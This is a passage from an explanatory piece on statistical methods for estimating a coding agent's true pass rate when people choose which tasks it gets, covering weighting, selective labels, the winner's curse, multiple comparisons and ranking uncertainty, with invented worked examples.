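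The company also has to run every task it draws. Suppose team leads veto two of the 12 as too risky, and four of the other ten pass. The all-task estimate is then 42% if the vetoed tasks count as failures and 55% if they count as passes, before any sampling error. The draw also has to come from all the kept tasks, not just those the leads are willing to submit.

### Giving rare tasks more weight

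If nobody ran an audit, the existing results may still include a few hard tasks. Inverse-propensity weighting makes each of them stand for the similar tasks that people kept. A task's propensity, e, is its chance of going to the agent. Take category A from earlier, with 50 easy tasks that each have a 90% chance of going to the agent and 50 hard ones that each have a 10% chance. On average the agent gets 45 easy tasks and passes 40.5, and gets five hard tasks and passes 1.5. The calculation then has three steps:

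1. Divide the easy passes by their propensity: 40.5/0.9 = 45.
2. Divide the hard passes by theirs: 1.5/0.1 = 15.
3. Add the results and divide by the number of eligible tasks: (45 + 15)/100 = 60%.

This is the true all-task rate, although the routed rate is 84%. In general, with N eligible tasks and Y equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ (over routed tasks) Y/e.

The estimate is right on average because a task with propensity e is included in the sum with probability e, and dividing its result by e makes up for the times it is left out. This holds only if, among tasks with the same propensity, whether a task is given to the agent is unrelated to whether the agent would pass it.

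However, the estimate is unstable. If the agent passes 41 easy tasks and one hard task, the estimate is 56%. If it passes 40 easy tasks and two hard ones, the estimate is 64%, although the total is 42 both times. The standard error is about 12 points, compared with 7 for 50 tasks chosen at random. If the hard tasks had a propensity of only 1%, the agent would receive none of them in about 60% of quarters, and a single hard pass would add 100 points to the estimate. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of N, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but this version would give about 90% in a quarter with no hard tasks.

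The method fails completely when the propensity is zero, because a task that never appears in the sample can't be weighted. Every eligible task needs some chance of being routed, a condition called overlap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that analysts can't take overlap for granted when human experts make the choices. Some defendants, for example, may be ineligible for bail. The paper uses the experts' knowledge to fill part of the gap. A company could similarly count as failures all the tasks that every team lead refuses to hand over, but this assumes the leads are right that the agent would fail them.

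A routing program can create overlap by assigning a small share of tasks at random and recording the chance it used for each. The audit sample works the same way. The eight routed refactoring tasks were certain to be run, and each of the other 32 had a 12/32 chance, so each audited pass counts 2.67 times and the formula again gives 42%. *RouterWorld* (2026), which tests programs that route requests among language models, starts from logs in which a uniformly random rule chose the model. In a later stage, the router's own choices determine which results it gets, and a confident router may soon stop trying some models on some tasks.

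Weighting becomes much harder if the company wants to know what would have happened had another model taken over partway through a run. The weight is then a product of probability ratios, one for each later action. If the new model were twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the weight would be 2²⁰, or about a million. *The Replay Gap* (2026) points out a worse problem. An agent's actions are free text, so the old model had almost no chance of producing most of what the new one would have written, and overlap fails. Replaying the old log doesn't solve this, because the new model would have led the run into different situations.

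### Combining weights with predictions

A doubly robust estimate starts with a prediction g of the agent's chance on every eligible task and uses the weighted results to correct it. With R equal to 1 for routed tasks and 0 for kept ones, it is

(1/N) × Σ (over eligible tasks) [g + R(Y − g)/e].

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right, provided there is overlap. Suppose the predicted chances of passing in category A are 85% for easy tasks and 50% for hard ones, while the true chances are 90% and 30%.

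| Category A (true rate 60%) | Average estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong predictions alone | 67.5% |
| Wrong predictions, right propensities | 60% |
| Right predictions, wrong propensities | 60% |
| Wrong predictions, wrong propensities | 70% |

The wrong propensities here are 50% for every task. Combining them with the wrong predictions gives a slightly worse estimate than using those predictions alone, so double robustness doesn't help if both models leave out the same thing. Good predictions do reduce the standard error, from about 12 points to 10 when the propensities are also right. Most of the remaining standard error comes from the five hard tasks.

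### Adjusting for difficulty

The company can also use the predictions alone. If the record marks tasks as easy or hard, the company can weight each group's pass rate by its share of the eligible tasks, as Huang does. For category A, this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. Without such labels, someone has to estimate difficulty from the tasks themselves.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested how well this works for coding agents. They used a model from educational testing in which the log-odds of a pass equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They estimated the difficulty of tasks that many agents had attempted, then trained a regression to predict difficulty from a numerical summary of the task's text, from a language model's ratings of features such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs, or from both. Finally, they predicted results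 on held-out tasks.

| AUROC on held-out tasks | Agent's average rate only | With predicted difficulty | With difficulty estimated from actual results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSO (making code faster) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The AUROC measures only how well the predictions rank passes above failures. The predictions in the first column use no information about the tasks and still score above 0.5, because they separate strong agents from weak ones. Part of the 0.84 must also come from differences between agents, so it overstates how well the method can rank one agent's tasks.

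Predictions were much less accurate for a benchmark that was not used to fit the regression. On SWE-bench Pro, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.57 using the model's average rate and 0.91 using the actual results. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate. A company that applied a difficulty model from public benchmarks to its own code would be in the same position.

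A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a good estimate of a pass rate either. Halving every predicted chance would leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged, but it would halve the estimated rate on the kept tasks. Ge and colleagues report a measure closer to what the company needs, the error in predicting the ability of a new combination of model and scaffold before it had run anything. The error averaged 0.79 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of passing a task into 31% or 69%. Running about ten random tasks estimated ability equally well without the prediction.

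Once engineers have finished the tasks that leads kept, the company can use their solutions and tests to predict how difficult those tasks would be for the agent. Adding the reference solution and tests improved predictions on most of these benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratings reached 0.85 with all the information, compared with 0.79 from the problem statement alone. But these benchmarks also had results for the whole range of tasks. If the company trains a difficulty model only on the tasks that leads handed over, it has to extrapolate to the ones they kept.

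### When the team lead knows something the record doesn't

Weighting, doubly robust estimates and difficulty adjustment all compare tasks that look the same in the record. They fail if the person choosing which tasks to give the agent can see a difference between those tasks that affects whether the agent passes.

Suppose half of category A's hard tasks are in well-tested code, where the agent has a 50% chance of passing, and half are in old code, where it has a 10% chance. Both kinds are recorded only as "hard". The team leads know the code and pick all five of the agent's hard tasks from the well-tested half, so 2.5 pass on average. Weighting then gives (45 + 2.5/0.1)/100 = 70%, although the true rate is 60%. Averaging the easy and hard groups also gives 70%, as does the doubly robust estimate if its predictions come from the same record.

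Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues studied it in 2018 using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would have missed a hearing or committed a crime only if the judge releases that person. The judge may notice things in the courtroom that the data leave out, so released defendants may be safer than detained ones with the same record. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty for AI systems in general, where the evaluation data come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

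Both bail studies used differences between judges. If courts assign cases more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix, and the most lenient one leaves the fewest outcomes unknown. The same method could work for team leads. If one lead received 30 of the 150 bugs at random and gave 24 to the agent, and 15 passed, the no-assumption range from those 30 bugs would be 50% to 70%, compared with 27% to 87% for the whole record. That range also applies to the other bugs, although a sample of 30 adds a margin of up to about 18 points at each end. If leads choose their own bugs, or if that lead works on an easier part of the product, the range can't be extended to the other bugs.

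*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only bounds when the decision-maker sees information that is not in the record. It obtains an exact answer only if the record contains everything relevant and overlap holds. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) covers the cases in between by limiting how much hidden information can matter. For bug fixes, the company might assume that the agent's pass rate on kept bugs is between the routed rate and 20 points below it. The all-task rate is then 56% to 68%. The 20-point limit is a judgment, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

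### Logs of routed models

Several recent papers apply these methods to language models. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) explains that a router's log contains only the result from the model it chose for each query, not how the others would have done. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) trains a router on such logs and corrects for how earlier choices determined which results were recorded. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains on only the chosen model's result, using benchmarks that have every model's score. *RouterWorld* also stores every model's result and reveals only the chosen model's. The complete scores let researchers check the router's choices afterwards. But a program does the routing in both tests, so they don't show how well the methods work when a person chooses the model using information that isn't in the log.

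Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) address that situation in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. In one of their examples, a repository's difficulty can affect both which coding assistant a developer picks and whether the change works. They combine a large log of users' choices, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a replay system that runs any model on stored inputs. The replays show what each model would have produced, and the experiment shows how to score those outputs without the bias in users' choices. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, the replays and the experiment are enough to find each model's average performance. The log can make the estimate more precise, but the comparison is valid without it.

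None of the six tested ways of using the log was best everywhere. Results depended largely on the amount of experimental data and on how closely the log matched the outcome of interest. If an automated check can score any output, a company doesn't need the experiment to learn how to score. It can replay the agent on a random sample of kept tasks, as in the audit. The proof covers only single-round generation in which the user's hidden traits don't affect the output once the input is known, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that a developer corrects as it works.

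### Modeling the hidden information

The economist James Heckman developed a model in the 1970s for data selected partly on unrecorded factors. It is commonly used to study wages, which researchers observe only for people with jobs. Applied to agents, the model has two equations. In the first, a lead hands over a task if a score based on its recorded features, plus an unrecorded part, is above zero. In the second, the agent passes if another score, with its own unrecorded part, is above zero. The two unrecorded parts follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, the unrecorded factors that make leads more likely to hand over a task also tend to make a pass more likely.

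The method has a two-step version for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as hours saved. Analysts first estimate each task's routing score t from its recorded features. They then fit the outcome on the routed tasks, adding φ(t)/Φ(t) as an extra variable, where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. This variable is the average unrecorded part among routed tasks. It is 0.35 when 80% of tasks are routed and 1.40 when 20% are, so the same ρ requires a correction four times as large. For passes and failures, analysts usually fit the two equations together.

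The refactoring record shows how much depends on ρ. With no recorded features, a coverage of 20% and a routed rate of 75% imply these all-task rates:

| Assumed ρ | All-task rate for refactoring |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 26% |

Six passes in eight runs fit every row equally well. To estimate ρ, the company needs a variable that affects routing but not success. The team's workload might work, if leads hand over more tasks in busy weeks and the tasks themselves are no different in those weeks. Without such a variable, the estimate of ρ depends on the assumed shape of the bell curve, and if that shape is wrong, the correction can be badly wrong in small samples. Even with a good variable, eight refactoring tasks are far too few to fit the model.

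### Which method needs the least?

This table lists the methods from fewest assumptions to most. The order is partly a matter of judgment, since Heckman's model does not need an assumption that the three methods above it require, but it needs others.

| Method | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| Bounds | The record of eligible tasks and results is correct |
| Audit sample | The draw is random, and the agent runs every drawn task under normal conditions |
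| Weighting with logged chances | The program really used those chances, and none is zero |
| Bounds with a limit on hidden selection | The chosen limit is large enough |
| Doubly robust estimate from records | The record contains everything that affects both routing and success, every task had some chance, and one of the two models is right |
| Weighting with estimated chances | The same, but the model of routing has to be right |
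| Difficulty adjustment | The record contains everything relevant, and the difficulty model holds for kept tasks |
| Heckman's model | Both equations and the bell curve are right, and some variable affects routing but not success |

An audit can also test the methods below it. Suppose a difficulty model predicts that the agent would pass 60% of the kept refactoring tasks, and the audit finds four passes in 12. If the prediction were right, four or fewer passes would occur about 6% of the time. That is a reason to distrust the model, though 12 runs are too few to be conclusive. If the company has the budget for only one, I would choose the audit over the model.

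## What goes wrong when categories are chosen by their own results?

A category that stands out for its high pass rate will usually do worse on its next tasks, and one that stands out for a low rate will usually do better. A company that stops giving the agent tasks in the low-scoring category will never see that improvement.

Suppose a report covers 20 categories of 10 tasks each, and the agent's true pass rate is 70% in every one. A given category has a 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, chance of a perfect score. The chance that at least one of the 20 gets one is

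1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰ = 44%.

By the same calculation, there is a 96% chance that at least one category scores 9 or more and a 62% chance that at least one scores 4 or fewer. On average, the top category scores 94% and the bottom one 42%, a gap of 52 points, even though the agent is equally good at both.

### Small categories at both ends

Large categories rarely produce such extremes. At a true pass rate of 70%, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points with 10 tasks and 4.6 with 100. If half of the 20 categories had 100 tasks instead of 10, one of the small categories would have the highest pass rate about 96% of the time and the lowest about 95% of the time.

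*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) traces many serious mistakes to ignorance of the standard error formula. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, but so are the counties with the highest rates. Someone who looked only at the lowest rates might conclude that country life is healthy. In a county of 100 people, a single death is enough to move the county from one end of the ranking to the other.

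Wainer also looked at fifth-grade test scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the top 50 schools were among the smallest 3%, about four times as many as expected. But nine of the bottom 50 were also among the smallest, and overall, size and score were almost unrelated. Advocates of small schools had cited evidence like the top-50 result. A manager who looks only at the agent's best categories could make the same mistake.

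### Why the winner does worse on a retest

A high score can come from ability, luck or both, and choosing the highest score favors categories that were lucky. The luck doesn't carry over, so the score tends to fall on new tasks. Statisticians call this fall "regression to the mean" and the overestimate in the original score the "winner's curse". In the example, the top category would fall from 94% to 70% on average. If the true rates differed, part of its lead would be real and the fall would usually be smaller. Partial pooling reduces the overestimate.

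*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage for a candidate fixed in advance, but not for whichever one scored highest. The Wilson interval for ten passes out of ten starts at 72%, so it excludes the true rate of 70%. Wilson intervals would contain that rate 92% of the time for a category picked before the results came in, but only 56% of the time for the top category.

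*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks, where the competitors are models or agents instead of categories. The top scores were too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the two largest overestimates were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, but seven of the 13 records set there in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

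They also tested this directly by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score differed between the halves by an average of 2.4 points across the benchmarks, and their correction reduced the difference to 0.7 points.

The correction works by drawing smaller random samples of the tasks, ranking the competitors again on each sample, and measuring how far each new winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. It would work poorly for a category with ten passes out of ten, because every sample from it is also perfect.

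### Allowing for many comparisons

If the company tests 20 categories against a 70% target at the usual 5% level, it can expect about one false finding even if every category's true pass rate is 70%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each category is tested at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of even one false finding, the "family-wise error rate", at or below 5%. The correction is very strict for small categories. In a two-sided test, with half of the 0.25% at each end, the agent would need 19 straight passes to show that its pass rate in a category is above 70%, so a category of ten tasks could never qualify.

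The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position times 0.05/20, and counts that one and all those before it as findings. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The company would report five categories without a correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. Limiting the false discovery rate is sensible if an engineer will next read some failed runs, since little harm is done if one afternoon in twenty is wasted on a false finding.

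If the company had named one category before seeing any results, it could test that category at 5% without a correction.

### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows each category's pass rate against its number of tasks, with limits around the overall rate that narrow as the number of tasks grows. *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) recommended them for comparing institutions such as hospitals. They are now standard in Britain's National Health Service, according to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*. The usual limits are two and three standard errors from the overall rate, which correspond to roughly 95% and 99.8% limits.

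For the invented company, with an overall pass rate of 76%, the 95% limits are:

| Category (invented data) | Tasks | Pass rate | Limits if the true rate is 76% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | 20 | 95% | 57–95% |
| Bug fixes | 60 | 68% | 65–87% |
| Refactoring | 8 | 75% | 46–100% |
| Migrations | 3 | 100% | 27–100% |

Migrations have the highest pass rate but are well within the limits. Documentation is just outside, because its upper limit is 94.6% before rounding. It would be inside if the limits were calculated with exact binomial probabilities.

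Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, found that the true chance of crossing such limits can differ a lot from the stated one, because event counts are whole numbers. In the 20-category example, each category has a 7.6% chance of falling outside the 95% limits, instead of 5%. The ordinary limits don't correct for multiple comparisons, so the chance that at least one category falls outside them is 79%. Analysts can add limits that do correct for them, as in *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units*, which shows ordinary, Bonferroni and false-discovery limits on the same plot.

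The limits also assume that every category has the same true rate, which is unlikely for documentation and migrations. In a large enough sample, almost every category would fall outside them. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with models that allow for ordinary differences between hospitals. Among 41 heart surgery units, the methods that allowed for extra variation identified three outliers in total but agreed on only one. A category outside the limits is a good place to start reading runs, but the plot doesn't show why it falls outside.

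### How uncertain is a rank?

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2021) shows how to put an interval around a rank. The analyst first calculates an interval for the difference between one category and each of the others, making the intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true differences 95% of the time. If these intervals show B categories to be clearly better and W clearly worse, the category's rank among K is between B + 1 and K − W. In the paper's example of five US areas ranked by upward income mobility, Trenton is third, with one area clearly above it and one clearly below, so its rank is between 2 and 4.

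This interval gives 95% confidence about the rank of one category chosen in advance. Conclusions about the whole ranking require simultaneous intervals, which cover every rank at once and are usually wider. Mogstad and colleagues also construct a set that contains the best category, or the best few, with 95% confidence.

In the invented record, only documentation's lead over bug fixes is close to clear. After a correction for three comparisons, the interval for that lead just includes zero. Every category therefore has a rank interval of 1 to 4, so the data don't establish any order.

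Large benchmarks can also leave agents' ranking uncertain. Xu and colleagues calculated 80% rank intervals for 173 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The two tied leaders could each rank anywhere from first to sixth, and the leading group contained 13 agents. With 99% intervals, the group contained 29.

### When results decide the routing

Now suppose the company gives the agent three trial tasks in each category and drops any category with fewer than two passes. If the agent's true pass rate in a category is 70%, it has a 2.7% chance of passing none of the tasks and an 18.9% chance of passing exactly one. The company therefore has about a 22% chance of dropping the category, and if it does, the category's recorded pass rate stays at 0% or 33%.

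The company can correct the opposite mistake, keeping a category where the agent is weak, because it continues to see results. A category with a true pass rate of 40% has a 35% chance of being kept after the trial, but the agent will then fail most of its further tasks in that category. If the company wrongly drops a category, it gets no further results that could reveal the mistake.

If every category has a true rate of 70% and the company gives each surviving category another 27 tasks, the record will look like this on average:

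| Decision after three tasks | Share of categories | Average recorded pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped | 22% | 29% |
| Kept | 78% | 71% |
| All categories | 100% | 62% |

The average category appears 8 points worse than it is. The pass rate over all runs would still be about 70% because the dropped categories contribute so few runs, so you couldn't detect the problem from that rate.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that under a wide range of rules for choosing the next task, each category's average result is too low in expectation, unless the number of tasks it gets doesn't depend on its own results. The proof requires that a better record never makes a category less likely to get the next task, and that when a category is passed over, its record doesn't affect which of the others gets the task. The bias arises because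 a category that starts with lucky results gets more tasks, which bring its average back down towards the true rate, while one that starts with unlucky results gets fewer, so its average tends to stay low.

Their smallest example has two categories with true rates μ₁ and μ₂. Each gets one task, and a third task goes to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. The biases are

first category: −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

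second category: −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁).

If both true rates are 70%, the first category's average is 7.4 points too low and the second's is 3.2 points too low.

Reporting only the surviving categories creates the opposite bias. Among categories with a true rate of 70%, those that pass the trial average 81% on their three trial tasks. Running the 27 later tasks reduces this error to about 1 point, but a company that published its results straight after the trial would overstate the agent's pass rate by 11 points. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) treats this as a form of the "file-drawer problem", in which analysts report only results above some threshold.

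Updates to an agent can suffer from the same bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard error. Suppose the change lowers the pass rate by 5 points and the standard error is also 5 points. If the company accepts the change only when it measures a gain, it will accept it 16% of the time. In those cases, the change will appear to raise the pass rate by 2.6 points on average.

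### Fresh data, random exploration and fixed rules

Fresh tasks remove the winner's curse from a category's score if the company reports only the new results. If it adds 20 new tasks to the top category's original 10, the combined rate will average 78%, still 8 points too high. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply this principle to prompt tuning. They freeze a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly split a separate set of questions, using one part to choose a prompt and the other to score it. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, they found that reporting the winning prompt's original score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

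Without running new tasks, analysts can calculate an interval that accounts for how they chose the winner. But *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that these intervals are often very wide when several candidates are close, which is when the winner's curse is strongest.

Retesting the winners gives the company no new results for the categories it dropped. It can get some by continuing to send the agent a small random share of those categories' tasks, as an ongoing audit sample. Suppose a dropped category has 30 tasks a quarter and the agent gets 10% of them. After a year, the 12 new results would give an unbiased estimate of the agent's pass rate, with a margin of error of about 26 points. That estimate is rough, but it would often be enough to show that a recorded 0% was bad luck.

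Bandit algorithms choose among options under uncertainty. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* lists several, including epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best record but sometimes picks at random. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias in its averages essentially disappeared in long runs. A purely greedy rule left weaker options with averages far too low, because it stopped trying them after the first few rounds.

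Nie and colleagues also tested ways of correcting the averages that such rules produce. Inverse-propensity weighting removed the bias but raised the average squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times that of the plain averages. Holding back half of the results for estimation also removed the bias, and in small samples it raised the squared error by at most 35%. For a company with few tasks, holding back results is probably better.

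Fixing the rules in advance stops the company from choosing comparisons because they look striking, and makes it possible to calculate the error rates before anyone acts. But the three-task trial also followed a fixed rule, and its results were still biased. A written rule therefore needs to include some exploration, and the report should list the categories the company dropped, with their task counts.

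*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) describes a case where the winner's curse helps: a team picks the highest-scoring model and then tests updates to it on the same questions. The chosen model's lucky score is harder to beat, so the team is less likely to adopt an update that isn't a real improvement. This holds only if the team chose the candidate updates without using those results. The same luck may lead the team to reject some good updates.

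### When a noisy ranking is good enough

A company can make a good choice from a ranking even if the winner's score is too high. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the error in the winner's score from "regret", the amount lost by not choosing the option that is truly best. In their simulations, choosing the option with the highest uncorrected average limited regret best whenever the options really differed. If all the options are equal, as in the 20-category example, any choice has zero regret.

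Suppose a company's engineers have time to supervise the agent on 20 more tasks, all from one of two categories. The true pass rates are 80% and 70%, and the company has 10 results from each category. If it picks the category with the higher score and breaks ties at random, it will choose the wrong one about 31% of the time. On average, this lowers the expected pass rate by 3.1 points, which means 0.6 extra failures in 20 tasks. Detecting such a difference reliably would take roughly 290 tasks per category, far more effort than the mistake justifies. If people review the agent's work and the company can switch categories next month, it should choose the category with the higher score.

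A ranking is not enough if the decision depends on the pass rate itself. A company that wants to accept the agent's work in a category without review needs to know whether the true pass rate is 94% or 70%, and the category could rank first out of 20 with either rate.

Mistakes can also be expensive or hard to reverse. Mogstad and colleagues re-examined an experiment that helped low-income families in the Seattle area move to neighborhoods whose estimated upward mobility was in the top third for the county. They found that a neighborhood might be in that group only because of statistical noise. A family that has moved because of a noisy ranking can't easily move back.
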